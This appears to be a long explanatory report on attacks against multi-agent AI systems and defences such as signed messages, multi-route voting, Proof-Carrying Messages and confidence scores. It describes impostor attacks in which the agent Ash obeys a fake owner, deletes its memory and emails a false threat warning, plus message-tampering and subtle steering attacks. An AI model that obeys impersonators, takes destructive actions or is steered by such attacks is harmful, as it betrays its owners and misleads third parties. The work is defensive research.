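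Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these tags. They trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which tag surrounded a piece of text, using the same text under every tag so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put ordinary user messages inside "tool" tags. Across four models, the classifier gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that these messages were user text, because they still sounded like a user. The probability should have been close to zero if the tags alone determined the result.

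An attacker can also succeed just by claiming to be the user. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the team hid the same command in a web page and varied the words around it, sometimes stating that the text came from the user. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly inside the model as user text, and 70% when it registered most strongly.

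Ye and colleagues studied four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for larger or newer ones. Models can also learn to refuse familiar attacks without getting better at tracking where text came from, which the team thinks is why some do well on standard tests but fail against attackers who keep trying new wording.

A display name in a chat message is weaker evidence than a tag, because the sender chooses it. If the owner's name is Chris, his messages appear under "Chris", and so do an impersonator's. The name is equally probable whether the owner or an impersonator sent the message, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

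### An impostor with the owner's name

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a small group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. Each agent had a human owner, a virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a group-chat service. The agents could run commands on their machines and edit any file in their workspaces, including their own instructions.

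One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to Chris. A researcher who did not own Ash repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel.

Ash refused again. Every Discord account has a user ID that stays the same when the display name changes, and this "Chris" had the same ID as the person Ash had just turned away.

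The researcher kept the false name and opened a new private channel with Ash. The researcher's ID was still the same, but Ash could not access the earlier conversation or its record of suspicious behaviour from the new channel. Ash judged the sender mainly by display name and tone, and accepted the researcher as its owner.

Ash began obeying privileged requests, including one to shut down the system. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, personality and records of past conversations. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access by adding new instructions. The published logs include a later session in which the team worked on recovery.

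After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to spread a false report. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that a named person was threatening him and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its full mailing list. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but a temporary suspension prevented this. The email really did come from Ash's address, so checking the sender would not have revealed the impostor to recipients.

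These cases show that the weakness exists, but not how common it is. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and in another test an agent rejected more than 14 variations of fake system commands and authority tags.

The setup was also riskier than OpenClaw recommends. OpenClaw advises against having several people use its agents and against giving untrusted people direct access to channels such as Discord. The team ignored this advice and lifted the usual restrictions on tools. Following the advice would have kept the impostor from messaging the agent.

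### Display names and fixed identifiers

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID next to their name in the agent's standing instructions. The agent could then compare IDs in any Discord channel, even one with no history. They call this a partial fix because it works only on Discord. An agent that also takes instructions by email or through other services would need a reliable identifier for each, which some services may not provide.

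Ash could also edit its own instructions, so an attacker who deceived it once could replace the owner's ID with their own. The model would still have to compare the IDs itself, with the sender's ID as one more piece of text among many. It would be safer for ordinary software to compare the IDs and block a stranger's message before the model reads it.

Software that checks senders against a list of permitted users has to compare the right field. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-53849*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.7 checked Discord users' display names against the list, so anyone with a Discord account could gain access by copying a permitted name. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the problem's severity 8.6 out of 10.

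GitLab's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* describes a similar flaw in OpenClaw's optional Nextcloud Talk plugin. The allowlist contained user IDs, but the plugin could compare them with display names, so an attacker could get in by using a listed user's ID as a display name. OpenClaw now recommends fixed IDs for Discord and turns off name matching by default, and the setting that turns it back on has "dangerously" in its name.

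Even a correct ID shows only which account sent a message, not who was using it. In another of the February tests, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents rightly refused to believe him, but they checked the story by messaging Andy's Discord account. The reply was "I am still me, your creator," which an impostor in control of the account would also have said.

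False names are also common outside the laboratory. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports that in one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from attackers who were testing stolen passwords under the name of a popular AI agent. That was about 50% more than all the genuine agent visits that Cequence, the security company that supplied the figures, counted across five industries that week. A site that let the agent skip its usual checks because of its name would have let the attackers skip them too.

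*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied orchestrators, agents that hand out work to other agents. Each orchestrator had four helpers, one of which had a harmful or careless goal. Each helper was labelled as coming from either the orchestrator's own family of models or a different one. The orchestrator obtained the risky helper's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were true and 74.6% when they were reversed. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because in the paper's examples the mix of models behind them also changes.

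Mao and colleagues then tried two remedies with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, in three software environments. The table shows their score for harm at the end of a task, where higher is worse.

| Environment | Ordinary labels | Hidden labels | Labels proved genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 |

Proving the labels genuine made the outcome worse in all three environments, though barely in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues think the proof made the labels more persuasive. A genuine label shows which model a helper runs on, but not whether someone has given it a harmful goal. Hiding the labels improved most of the study's other measures, such as how often the orchestrator missed a risk, but reduced final harm only in OpenClaw. The forced check changed final harm by no more than one point in any environment.

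### Messages altered on the way

An attacker that can alter messages between two honest agents may not need a false name, because the altered message still carries the real sender's name.

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an Agent-in-the-Middle attack, in which the attacker can read and change the messages going to one agent but cannot tamper with the agents themselves or any other messages. The attacker knows what task the group is working on, but not how the group is organised or which models it uses. A separate language model writes the false messages and adapts them as the conversation continues.

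The team tested groups of three to six GPT-4o agents, built with two common frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, on science questions and short programming tasks. The attacker tried either to change the result in a specific way or to make the group refuse the task. The attacker's average success rate ranged from 40.7% to 99.3%, depending on the task, the framework and how the agents were connected.

Adding unwanted code to a program was easier than changing a correct answer, probably because the rest of the program still worked. Success also depended on which agent's incoming messages the attacker changed. In one test, three AutoGen agents discussed biology questions in a fixed speaking order. Changing the messages sent to the second speaker produced the attacker's answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the third. The third agent spoke last, so the others had less chance to challenge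 it.

He et al. also attacked two systems in which agents play roles in a software company. In MetaGPT, the attack succeeded at least 75.7% of the time, whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded when it targeted the chief executive or chief product officer, but it succeeded 45.4% to 69.3% of the time when it targeted the chief technology officer or programmer. ChatDev fixes the goal and expected output of each stage, which limits what an agent can pass on. The two vulnerable agents took part in the coding stage, which the attacker wanted to change.

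It is hard to say which way of connecting agents is safest. He and colleagues found that a chain, where each agent hears only from the one before, was usually the easiest to attack. Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, rebuilt the attack from its published description and found almost the opposite when AutoGen agents answered multiple-choice questions:

| How the agents are connected | Success, He and colleagues | Success, Lun and colleagues |
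|---|---|---|
| In a chain | 93.1% | 20.1% |
| In a tree | 40.7% | 57.9% |
| Each to every other | 43.9% | 83.7% |
| At random | 51.5% | 78.2% |

The first column covers biology questions, and the second covers a wider range of science and technology. The two teams also used different models, and Lun and colleagues had no access to the original attack code. Any of these could explain the difference, so a designer should not count on the shape of the network for protection.

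A later attack, described in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026), makes smaller changes over several rounds of conversation. The attacker controls some of the links between agents and can watch them for a long time. The attacker uses a model trained to plan a series of changes and keep each altered message close to the original. In tests on groups of Llama 3.1 agents connected in three ways, the attack succeeded 71.8% to 95.3% of the time across programming, research and question-answering tasks. These rates are not directly comparable with those of He and colleagues, because in the newer attack the attacker chooses a goal for each task and can pick one that is likely to succeed.

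Yan and colleagues also had a language model check every message for tampering. Their attack scored 67.5% to 82.6% for avoiding detection, compared with 12.1% to 48.5% for the earlier attack. But an attack that needs several changes gives the checker several chances to catch it. If each change independently had a 75% chance of passing, three changes would all pass only 42% of the time.

A checker that stops the conversation at every alarm must also let honest messages through. Yan and colleagues give no false alarm rate. Lun and colleagues tested a language-model checker that cut successful attacks to almost zero, but in one configuration it blocked 44.2% of legitimate outputs. In a separate test with MetaGPT, it let some attacks through, and the models processed 35 times as many tokens as they did without it.

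### Why encryption between hops is not enough

Encryption is the usual way to protect messages in transit. TLS, the standard that secures web connections, prevents someone listening on the network from reading a message or changing it unnoticed. But it protects only one connection at a time. Agents run by different companies often communicate through a gateway, which creates two connections:

1. The sending agent encrypts "refund $20" and sends it to the gateway.
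2. The gateway decrypts the message so that it can route, filter or record it.
3. The gateway encrypts the message again and sends it to the receiving agent.

The gateway has the message in plain text during the second step, so an attacker who controls the gateway can change it to "refund $2,000" before the third step. Both connections are still secure, and the receiving agent's check passes because it shows only that the message did not change after leaving the gateway.

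### Signatures and independent routes

The sending agent can prevent this by signing the message before sending it, since the gateway cannot sign a changed amount with the agent's key. The gateway can still read the message or refuse to deliver it. As with the fire sensors, the private key has to stay secret, and the receiver has to get the matching public key from a source that the gateway cannot alter. The receiver also has to reject unsigned messages.

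Someone also has to issue, store and replace the keys. Lun and colleagues argue that this is a burden when many organisations run their own agents, and a poor fit for software that tends to leak information from its context. Their system, MIRROR, does without keys by sending copies of each message over several routes, such as different gateways. With five routes, it works as follows:

1. The sender puts the message into a standard form and computes its digest, a 32-byte hash.
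2. It sends the message and digest over three routes, and the digest alone over the other two.
3. The receiver looks for a digest that at least three of the five routes agree on. A route that delivers nothing in time counts as not agreeing.
4. If it finds one, it accepts a copy of the message that matches that digest. Otherwise, it rejects the message.

An attacker who controls two routes can change the message and compute a new digest, since this requires no secret. But the new digest gets only two votes, because the three honest routes still deliver the original digest. A sequence number and a timestamp in the message guard against replay.

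The limits are the same as for Byzantine generals who rely on intermediaries. With five routes, the receiver can get the right message despite two bad routes using MIRROR, or despite four bad routes using signatures. A signature also reveals a change when there is only one route, but the receiver then has no other copy to use.

MIRROR's figure assumes that an attacker has to break into each route separately. Suppose each provider has a 10% chance of being under an attacker's control, independently of the others. The chance that attackers control at least three of the five routes depends on how the sender divides them:

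| Routes per provider | Chance that attackers control a majority |
|---|---|
| All five through one provider | 10% |
| Two, two and one | 2.8% |
| One each through five providers | 0.86% |

Sending all five copies through one provider is no safer than sending one. Lun and colleagues therefore recommend that no single provider, region or organisation carry a majority of the routes. This can be hard to arrange because two providers with different names may rent the same equipment.

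Ordinary faults use up the same safety margin. If an attacker controls one route and two others are down, only two honest digests arrive and the receiver rejects the message. If an honest gateway changes even the spacing of the text, its copy may also no longer match the rest.

In tests with five routes, the attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two routes and always succeeded with three or more. Lun and colleagues point out that this follows from the majority rule, so the result mainly shows that the software worked as intended. All five routes ran on one shared system, so the tests did not show whether real routes would fail independently. The team also did not measure the delay from the extra copies. They consider signatures better wherever the keys are already in place.

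Both methods rely on the sending agent being honest. As *PCM* (2026) points out, proving who sent a message does not prove that its claims are true. If Ash had signed its false warning and sent it over five independent routes, every copy would have arrived intact.

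## Signed messages between AI agents: what a valid signature leaves unproved

Proof of origin matters most when agents belong to different companies, since neither company can see how the other's agent works. Many companies connect such agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google started. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations in April.

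### How A2A identifies an agent

An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses where it takes requests and the kinds of credential it accepts. Other agents read the card before they have any other reason to trust its owner. According to *Card Signing*, from the agent-building toolkit AG2, anyone who alters the card in transit can redirect requests to another machine, remove a login requirement or add skills the agent doesn't have.

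The owner can prevent this by signing the card. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains how this works in the current version:

1. The owner's software puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
2. It signs those bytes with a private key. It then attaches the signature, the key's name and a web address for the matching public key.
3. The client puts the card it received into the same form, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

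Both signing and checking are optional. Ghumare points out that even when the signature is valid, the client still has to decide whether to trust the key's owner. An attacker can copy a well-known agent's card, change only the address for requests, and sign the result with a new key. If the client fetches the public key from the address the card gives, the signature passes. The client can detect the copy only if it knows which key the real company uses.

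A malicious agent can also get a genuine identity. Suppose a company's identity service issues a certificate to any agent that one of its developers registers. An attacker who takes over a developer's account can register "refund-agent-2" and receive a real certificate, so the agent's messages pass every later signature check. The company can revoke the certificate once it notices the attack, or require a second employee to approve each registration. A2A leaves such rules to its users and has no standard registry of agents.

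A2A does not sign individual messages. Chen, Zhu and colleagues note in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) that the A2A specification defines no integrity fields for messages, their parts or the finished work that agents return. Google Cloud's reference for version 1 of the protocol, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, puts the signature field on the agent card.

The sender's identity is not in the message. In Ghumare's example, the message consists of an ID, some text and a role that marks it as coming from a user. The credential is a token in the header of the web request that carries the message. A2A's 2025 documentation also separates the credential from the message.

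A token identifies the sender over a single connection, provided nobody steals it. But if the receiving agent forwards the message, the next agent sees only the forwarder's credential and must rely on the forwarder's claim about who wrote the text. Including the original token in the message would be worse, because every agent that handled the message could read and use the token.

Companies can add their own message signatures, such as the signed web requests described earlier. The next agent could then check who wrote the text, but a lying agent's false messages would also carry valid signatures.

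### Records the sender cannot write

Suppose a customer-service agent asks a payments agent to refund $120 on order 81. The customer-service agent says that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order and that the refund software passed its tests. It may have invented both claims, perhaps because it followed hidden instructions on a web page.

*PCM*, which Bravish Ghosh of Cygnux Labs published in October 2026, proposes Proof-Carrying Messages. In this protocol, an agent backs up its claims with records that it could not have written itself. The records come from a signer, a separate service that holds all the keys:

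1. Before the customer-service agent uses a tool, it asks the signer, which can allow the step, refuse it or ask a person. Here the signer asks Alice, who approves refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for the next hour.
2. The signer records the question and Alice's answer in a log that the agent cannot write to. A separate program, also outside the agent's control, runs the tests and reports the result to the signer.
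3. The agent writes its request and attaches the records that support its claims. The signer adds the time and a one-time number, then signs the whole message. It signs only under the name of the agent that asked.
4. The payments agent checks the signature, the records and Alice's limit. It already has the signer's public key, so it doesn't need to contact the signer.

The agent can show that a record is in the log without sending the whole log. The signer builds a Merkle tree by hashing every record, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left, which it signs. For each record, the agent supplies the neighbouring hash at every level of the tree, and the payments agent uses these hashes and the record to recompute the final hash. If anyone has changed the record, the result won't match the signed hash.

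A proof from a log of n records needs at most log₂ n neighbouring hashes, rounded up, which is 4 for the nine records in Ghosh's example and 20 for a million. A message with proof of approval is typically about 6 kilobytes, 13 times the size of the same request without proof, and takes one to two milliseconds to check.

### Proven, unproven and failed

The payments agent gives each claim one of three results:

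| What the customer-service agent sends | Result |
|---|---|
| "Alice approved this", with the matching records | Proven |
| "The tests passed", with a record from the program that ran them | Proven |
| "The tests passed", with only its own report | Unproven |
| "The tests passed", with no record | Unproven |
| "The tests passed", with a record showing that they failed | Failed |
| "Alice approved this", with an altered record | Failed |

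The payments agent rejects the whole message if any claim fails. It also rejects a request for $500, because that exceeds Alice's limit. It may treat an unproven claim as the sender's word, but not as established fact.

A receiver that can mark a message as unproven doesn't have to treat missing evidence as a lie or accept the message without it. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the receiver marked all 60 as unproven and rejected none.

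A step's name doesn't prove that a person approved it, because agents name their own steps. An agent could ask Alice to approve reading a file, name that step "refund-81-approved" and later cite her answer as approval for a refund. The protocol therefore requires three linked records: the step the agent proposed, the question the signer asked Alice, and her answer. In an early test, a receiver also accepted her approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one. Senders can now ask the receiver to check that the approval covers the exact request, and a receiver that requires approval accepts only approvals that pass this check.

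Alice's limit applies to each request separately, so a hijacked agent could ask for $200 several times within the hour unless the payments system tracks what it has already refunded on order 81. Because Alice also cannot withdraw her permission before it expires, the signer limits every permission to 24 hours at most.

### A test with 712 lies

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of them lies. He ran real software tests, web requests, file changes and human approvals, and labelled each message by what had actually happened. There were 16 kinds of lies, including invented events, edited records, replays and expired permissions.

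The receiver accepted 10 lies, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. Ghosh compared this with plain A2A and with his own models of six protocols in use:

| Protocol | What the receiver can check | Lies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing | 712 |
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | The card | 712 |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended receiver | 702 |
| Signed web requests | The sender's signature, the message's age and its one-time number | 682 |
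| SCITT, a standard for logs of signed statements | Whether the attached records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Who authorised a purchase, and its limits | 509 |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Who authorised a purchase, and its limits | 504 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | Each claim against records from someone other than the sender | 10 |

A receiver that combined AP2, SCITT and signed web requests would still have accepted 365 lies, because it could confirm that a record was in the log but had no rule for deciding whether the record supported the claim.

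The comparison is weaker evidence against the other protocols than it appears. Ghosh wrote the models from the protocols' specifications instead of running their software, and added them after he had seen his own protocol's results. He also chose the 712 lies, and 450 of them were about tests, websites and files, which the two payment protocols were never meant to prove anything about.

Ghosh also has a stake in the result, because he designed the protocol and the signer in the test was part of his product, Tracekit. In the first round, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies. He then fixed three faults the test had revealed, added 47 messages and ran the test again. The final score therefore comes largely from messages that had already helped him improve the protocol, which might accept a larger share of lies written by someone else.

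He reported missing two of the four targets he had set in advance. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had proper evidence, and the protocol proved 97.4%. It failed two honest claims to have contacted a website because the site had returned "not found", which the log recorded as an error. It also rejected 18 of 35 true messages written in unusual ways, such as one that gave an amount as 12000.0 instead of 12000.

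### Old evidence and a trusted signer

The protocol proves that a recorded event happened, but not that the record is still current. All 10 lies that got through cited genuine but outdated records. In five, the software had passed its tests, then someone changed the code and the tests failed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender had written a file twice and cited the first version.

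These were the only lies of this type in the test, and every one succeeded. The overall rate of 1.4% would therefore understate the risk from an attacker who used only this type of lie.

A receiver can reduce the risk by refusing evidence that is older than a set limit or that predates the latest change it knows about. If it has the file, it can compare the file's hash with the one in the record. Ghosh also plans a version in which the sender must include every record of its own activity since the event it cites. The signer would state which record was the latest, so the sender could not leave out a later failure. Each additional record would add about a kilobyte.

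The protocol also relies heavily on trust in the signer, because anyone with the signer's key can forge messages, approvals and log records. Independent witnesses can countersign the state of the log, which makes it easier to detect a rewritten history, but they do not countersign messages or approvals.

The receiver also relies on the program that ran the tests. A record that the tests passed means only that a particular command finished without an error. If the agent can edit the test settings, it may be able to make the command run no tests.

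Even so, protecting one small signing service should be easier than protecting a language model from everything it reads. That holds only if the signer is out of the agent's reach, for example under a different user account or on a different machine.

### How models respond to verified senders

A receiver may still leave the final decision to a language model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, studied how proof of the sender's identity affects that decision. Their tasks involve protected actions, such as paying a $100 expense claim. Each task has two versions with the same message, such as a statement that the expense has been approved. The message is true in one version and false in the other, and the model cannot tell which it has. It can pay, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

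One experiment tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super on 24 tasks. When a message's claim was false, adding proof of the sender's identity and authority to approve the action made Claude choose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 33 to 38 points more often. The increases were about the same when the claim was true.

The true and false claims had identical text, so no model could have told them apart. Acting more readily on an authorised approval can also be sensible if the people who give approvals are usually honest. But the result shows how much an attacker could gain by taking over an agent with authority to approve.

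The experiment could not separate the effect of identity from the effect of authority, so a second experiment, with 60 tasks and three models, tested identity without any authority to approve. The table shows how often each model chose the protected action when the claim was false.

| Added to the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
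| Wording that asserts authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Verified identity | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Identity that is out of date or doesn't apply | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Details with no bearing on authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

Verified identity changed only Nemotron's behavior, and Nemotron stopped acting on true claims as well as false ones. That result is hard to interpret because irrelevant details in the same format had a large effect in the opposite direction. Nemotron may have been reacting to the format of the added text rather than to the information about the sender. Claude never acted on the claims and Llama nearly always did, so an effect on either model would have been hard to detect.

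### Checking the proof outside the model

Zhu and colleagues also gave four models false claims with invalid proofs of authorisation, 240 times each. GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 0.8% of cases and Claude in none, but Nemotron requested it in 52.1% and Llama in 54.2%.

None of these 257 requests went through, because ordinary software checked each proof before the tool could act and refused every invalid one. This result follows from the design and isn't evidence of the models' judgement. It also holds only if there is no other way to reach the tool.

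The models saw only a description of the proof, so they could not have checked the signatures. They could sometimes spot a visible problem, though. In a separate test, reusing an old proof lowered GPT-5.4's rate of requests by 73.3 percentage points, but Llama's by only 3.3.

The software check can verify who signed an approval, whether the approval is recent and whether it matches the action, but not whether the expense was legitimate. If one signature is enough, an attacker who controls that signer can get a false claim paid.

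### Why two of three signers are safer than one

A company can require signatures from any two of three managers. An attacker who controls one manager can produce a valid signature, but one signature isn't enough for approval. Having more agents forward the claim doesn't change this, because forwarding a message doesn't give an agent the right to sign it.

Zhu and colleagues call the number of signers an attacker needs the authority cut:

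κ(x) = min |Q|, over all groups Q whose signatures are enough to authorise action x.

With two-of-three signing, the smallest such group has two members, so the cut is 2. If any one manager can sign alone, the cut is 1.

The table compares several rules, assuming that an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each manager's key, that each manager is away 10% of the time, and that all these events are independent.

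| Signatures required | Authority cut | Chance that the attacker can approve a false claim | Chance that absences block an honest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular manager | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 1 | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 2 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| Both of two | 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| All three | 3 | 0.013% | 27.1% |

Two-of-three signing is safer than relying on one particular manager, and less likely to hold up honest work. But if two managers keep their keys on the same server, one break-in is again enough to forge an approval. The rule also assumes that honest managers don't sign false claims, but two honest managers who see the same forged invoice may both approve it.

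By this measure, Ghosh's protocol has a cut of 1, because whoever holds the signer's key can forge everything the receiver checks.

Requiring more signatures limits which approvals are valid, but it doesn't limit what a model asks to do. Even when the attacker controlled no signers, Nemotron requested the protected action on 40% to 50% of false claims, depending on the signing rule. Claude, by contrast, requested the action on only 0.8% of true claims under two-of-three signing, so almost no legitimate work would have been done.

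In a separate test of the signing rules, Zhu and colleagues supplied Llama with proofs prepared by their test software. No false claims went through when the attacker had too few signers, and all did when it had enough. Only Llama passed the preliminary checks, which partly assessed behavior, so the result mainly confirms that the signing rules worked as intended.

### Requirements that get lost or changed

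Besides claims about approvals and events, agents pass on users' requests, which can change along the way. Suppose a user asks for a refund on order 81 "unless a replacement has already been sent". If the first agent shortens this to "refund order 81", the payments agent may issue the refund even though a replacement has been sent.

Chen and colleagues tested whether signing can prevent this. In their system, a coordinating agent reads the request, two workers each propose part of the answer, and a fourth agent combines the proposals. The tasks are artificial, with a few settings to choose and strict requirements that software can check exactly.

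The coordinator turns each requirement into a quote from the request and a rule that software can test. For the refund, the rule would be "if a replacement was sent, the refund is 0". Ordinary software then does the rest:

1. It drops any requirement whose quote does not appear in the request or whose rule it cannot read.
2. It signs the list before anyone else receives it.
3. It checks the signature when the list arrives, and stops if the list has changed.
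4. It tests the final decision against every rule. If the decision breaks one, the fourth agent gets a single chance to correct it before the system gives up.

Chen and colleagues compared this signed list with an unsigned version that had the same rules and checks, and with a plain structured list that had no checks. The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that broke one of the user's requirements.

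| Model | How agents pass on requirements | No attack | List changed on the way | False line added before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Plain list | 56.2% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unsigned rules | 14.6% | 79.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Signed rules | 14.6% | 0% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Plain list | 2.8% | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Unsigned rules | 11.1% | 50.0% | 80.6% |
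| gpt-oss-20b | Signed rules | 11.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | Plain list | 8.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| gemma-4-12b | Unsigned rules | 16.7% | 91.7% | 100% |
| gemma-4-12b | Signed rules | 16.7% | 0% | 97.2% |

Signing reduced harm from messages altered in transit to 0%. Without a signature, the software checked the decision against the attacker's version of the rules. The signed system prevented harm by stopping when a message had been altered, and it completed no tasks in that test, so an attacker who can alter messages can still block the work.

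When there was no attack, any benefit came from the checks, not the signature. Qwen3-8B broke far fewer requirements with signed or unsigned rules than with a plain list, but it didn't complete more tasks correctly. With signed rules, it got 43.8% of tasks right, the same share as with the plain list, and gave up on 39.6%. The other two models already made few mistakes with a plain list, and did slightly worse with rules because the coordinator sometimes wrote them incorrectly.

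Software was also better than a language model at spotting decisions that broke a requirement. On the same Qwen3-8B runs, with attacks that left the list intact, the software caught 78.7% of these decisions, while a model that saw the same information caught 59.0%. The software also raised fewer false alarms.

The last column of the table shows the main weakness. The attacker adds one line to the text that the coordinator reads, for example that the user has withdrawn a requirement. The quote check doesn't catch the false line, because it is now part of the request. The coordinator leaves out or changes the requirement, and the software signs the resulting list. In every case where the signed system then carried out a bad decision, the list was wrong before it was signed.

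The three models in the table are fairly small, but a small trial with GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, gave a similar result. When the rules were signed, the model broke a requirement in 1 of 12 tasks without the attack and 9 of 12 with it.

Chen and colleagues then designed checks to run before signing. The software separates what the user wrote from text that came from elsewhere, and looks for words such as "must" that no item on the list accounts for. If it finds a problem, it does not sign. When applied to the recorded runs of the three models in the table, these checks blocked every bad decision that the added line had caused.

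They also refused many ordinary requests: 45.8% for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b. The share of tasks completed correctly fell by less, 8.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 2.8 for gpt-oss-20b and zero for gemma-4-12b, because the system would have failed many of the refused tasks anyway.

This was close to a best case for the checks, because the team drew their word lists partly from the attacks. An attacker who used different wording might get past the checks. Chen and colleagues also recommend showing the user the list before the system does anything irreversible, but they did not test this.

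## Confidence scores computed from a model's word probabilities

Ordinary software can test a decision against a written rule, but no such rule exists for many reports between language-model agents. An agent's wrong answer to a chemistry question, for example, may look as plausible as a correct one. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Lingxi Zhang, Guangtao Zheng and Hanjie Chen look for a warning sign in the probabilities the model used to choose its words.

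### From probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, a 99% to 1% split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.056. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693, and an even split among four has 1.386.

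Most tokens in a message are easy to predict from the words before them, so an average over the whole message would hide a few uncertain choices. A controller, which is a program separate from the agents, therefore averages only the k highest entropies in the message:

U = (H₍₁₎ + H₍₂₎ + … + H₍k₎) / k.

It then converts U into a confidence score, C = g(U), where g is a function that falls as U rises.

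Suppose two agents each send a message of 100 tokens. In the honest message, 99 tokens have a 99% to 1% split and one has a 90% to 10% split. In the attacker's message, 98 tokens have a 99% to 1% split, one has an even split between two tokens and one has an even split among four. With k = 2 and g(U) = e^(−U), the results are:

| | Honest message | Attacker's message |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of all 100 tokens | 0.06 | 0.08 |
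| Average of the two highest, U | 0.19 | 1.04 |
| Confidence score, C | 0.83 | 0.35 |

The score measures uncertainty about words, which isn't always uncertainty about facts. A model may split its probability between "mostly nitrogen" and "mainly nitrogen" even though both give the same answer.

### Blocking and labelling

The controller can block every message that scores below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would deliver the honest message and block the attacker's. Alternatively, it can deliver both messages with their scores attached and instruct the receiving agents to give less weight to low-scoring messages.

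Labelling keeps an honest agent in the discussion when it is unsure, but it works only if the receiving model uses the number well. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) tested this with three honest copies of Mistral-7B that debated questions over three rounds. The copies averaged 53% accuracy without labels and 54% with labels based on entropy. Even perfect labels, 10 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one, raised accuracy only to 57%. When the team instead used the perfect scores to change how much attention the receiving model gave each answer, accuracy reached 67%. At least this fairly old model, then, left much of the information in the labels unused.

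### Attacks that resemble honest messages

Zhang, Zheng and Chen tested groups of agents that answered questions over several rounds. The agents were connected in a star, a chain or a sparse random network, and each agent read its neighbours' latest messages before writing again. Some agents had secret instructions to steer the group to a particular wrong answer. The tasks were multiple-choice knowledge questions from the MMLU test, school maths problems and reasoning puzzles.

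Earlier defences turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for messages that lie far from the rest. A detector trained on crude attacks can accept messages that lie too far from the honest ones. If it accepts any message that scores at least zero, every honest message scores at least γ, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, then it must accept every message within a distance γ/L of an honest one, including false ones.

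The team designed three attacks to exploit this:

- Slow Drift starts close to the honest messages and moves towards the wrong answer a little in each round.
- Benign Wrapper surrounds a short instruction to choose the wrong answer with sound reasoning.
- Chaos Seeding encourages honest agents to disagree, so that a false message no longer stands out.

Benign Wrapper messages were an average distance of 0.156 from honest ones. Honest messages that disagreed with each other were slightly further apart, at 0.162.

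The table shows accuracy on MMLU for agents running Llama-3.1-8B. G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN are two of the earlier defences.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Crude attack | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Slow Drift | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
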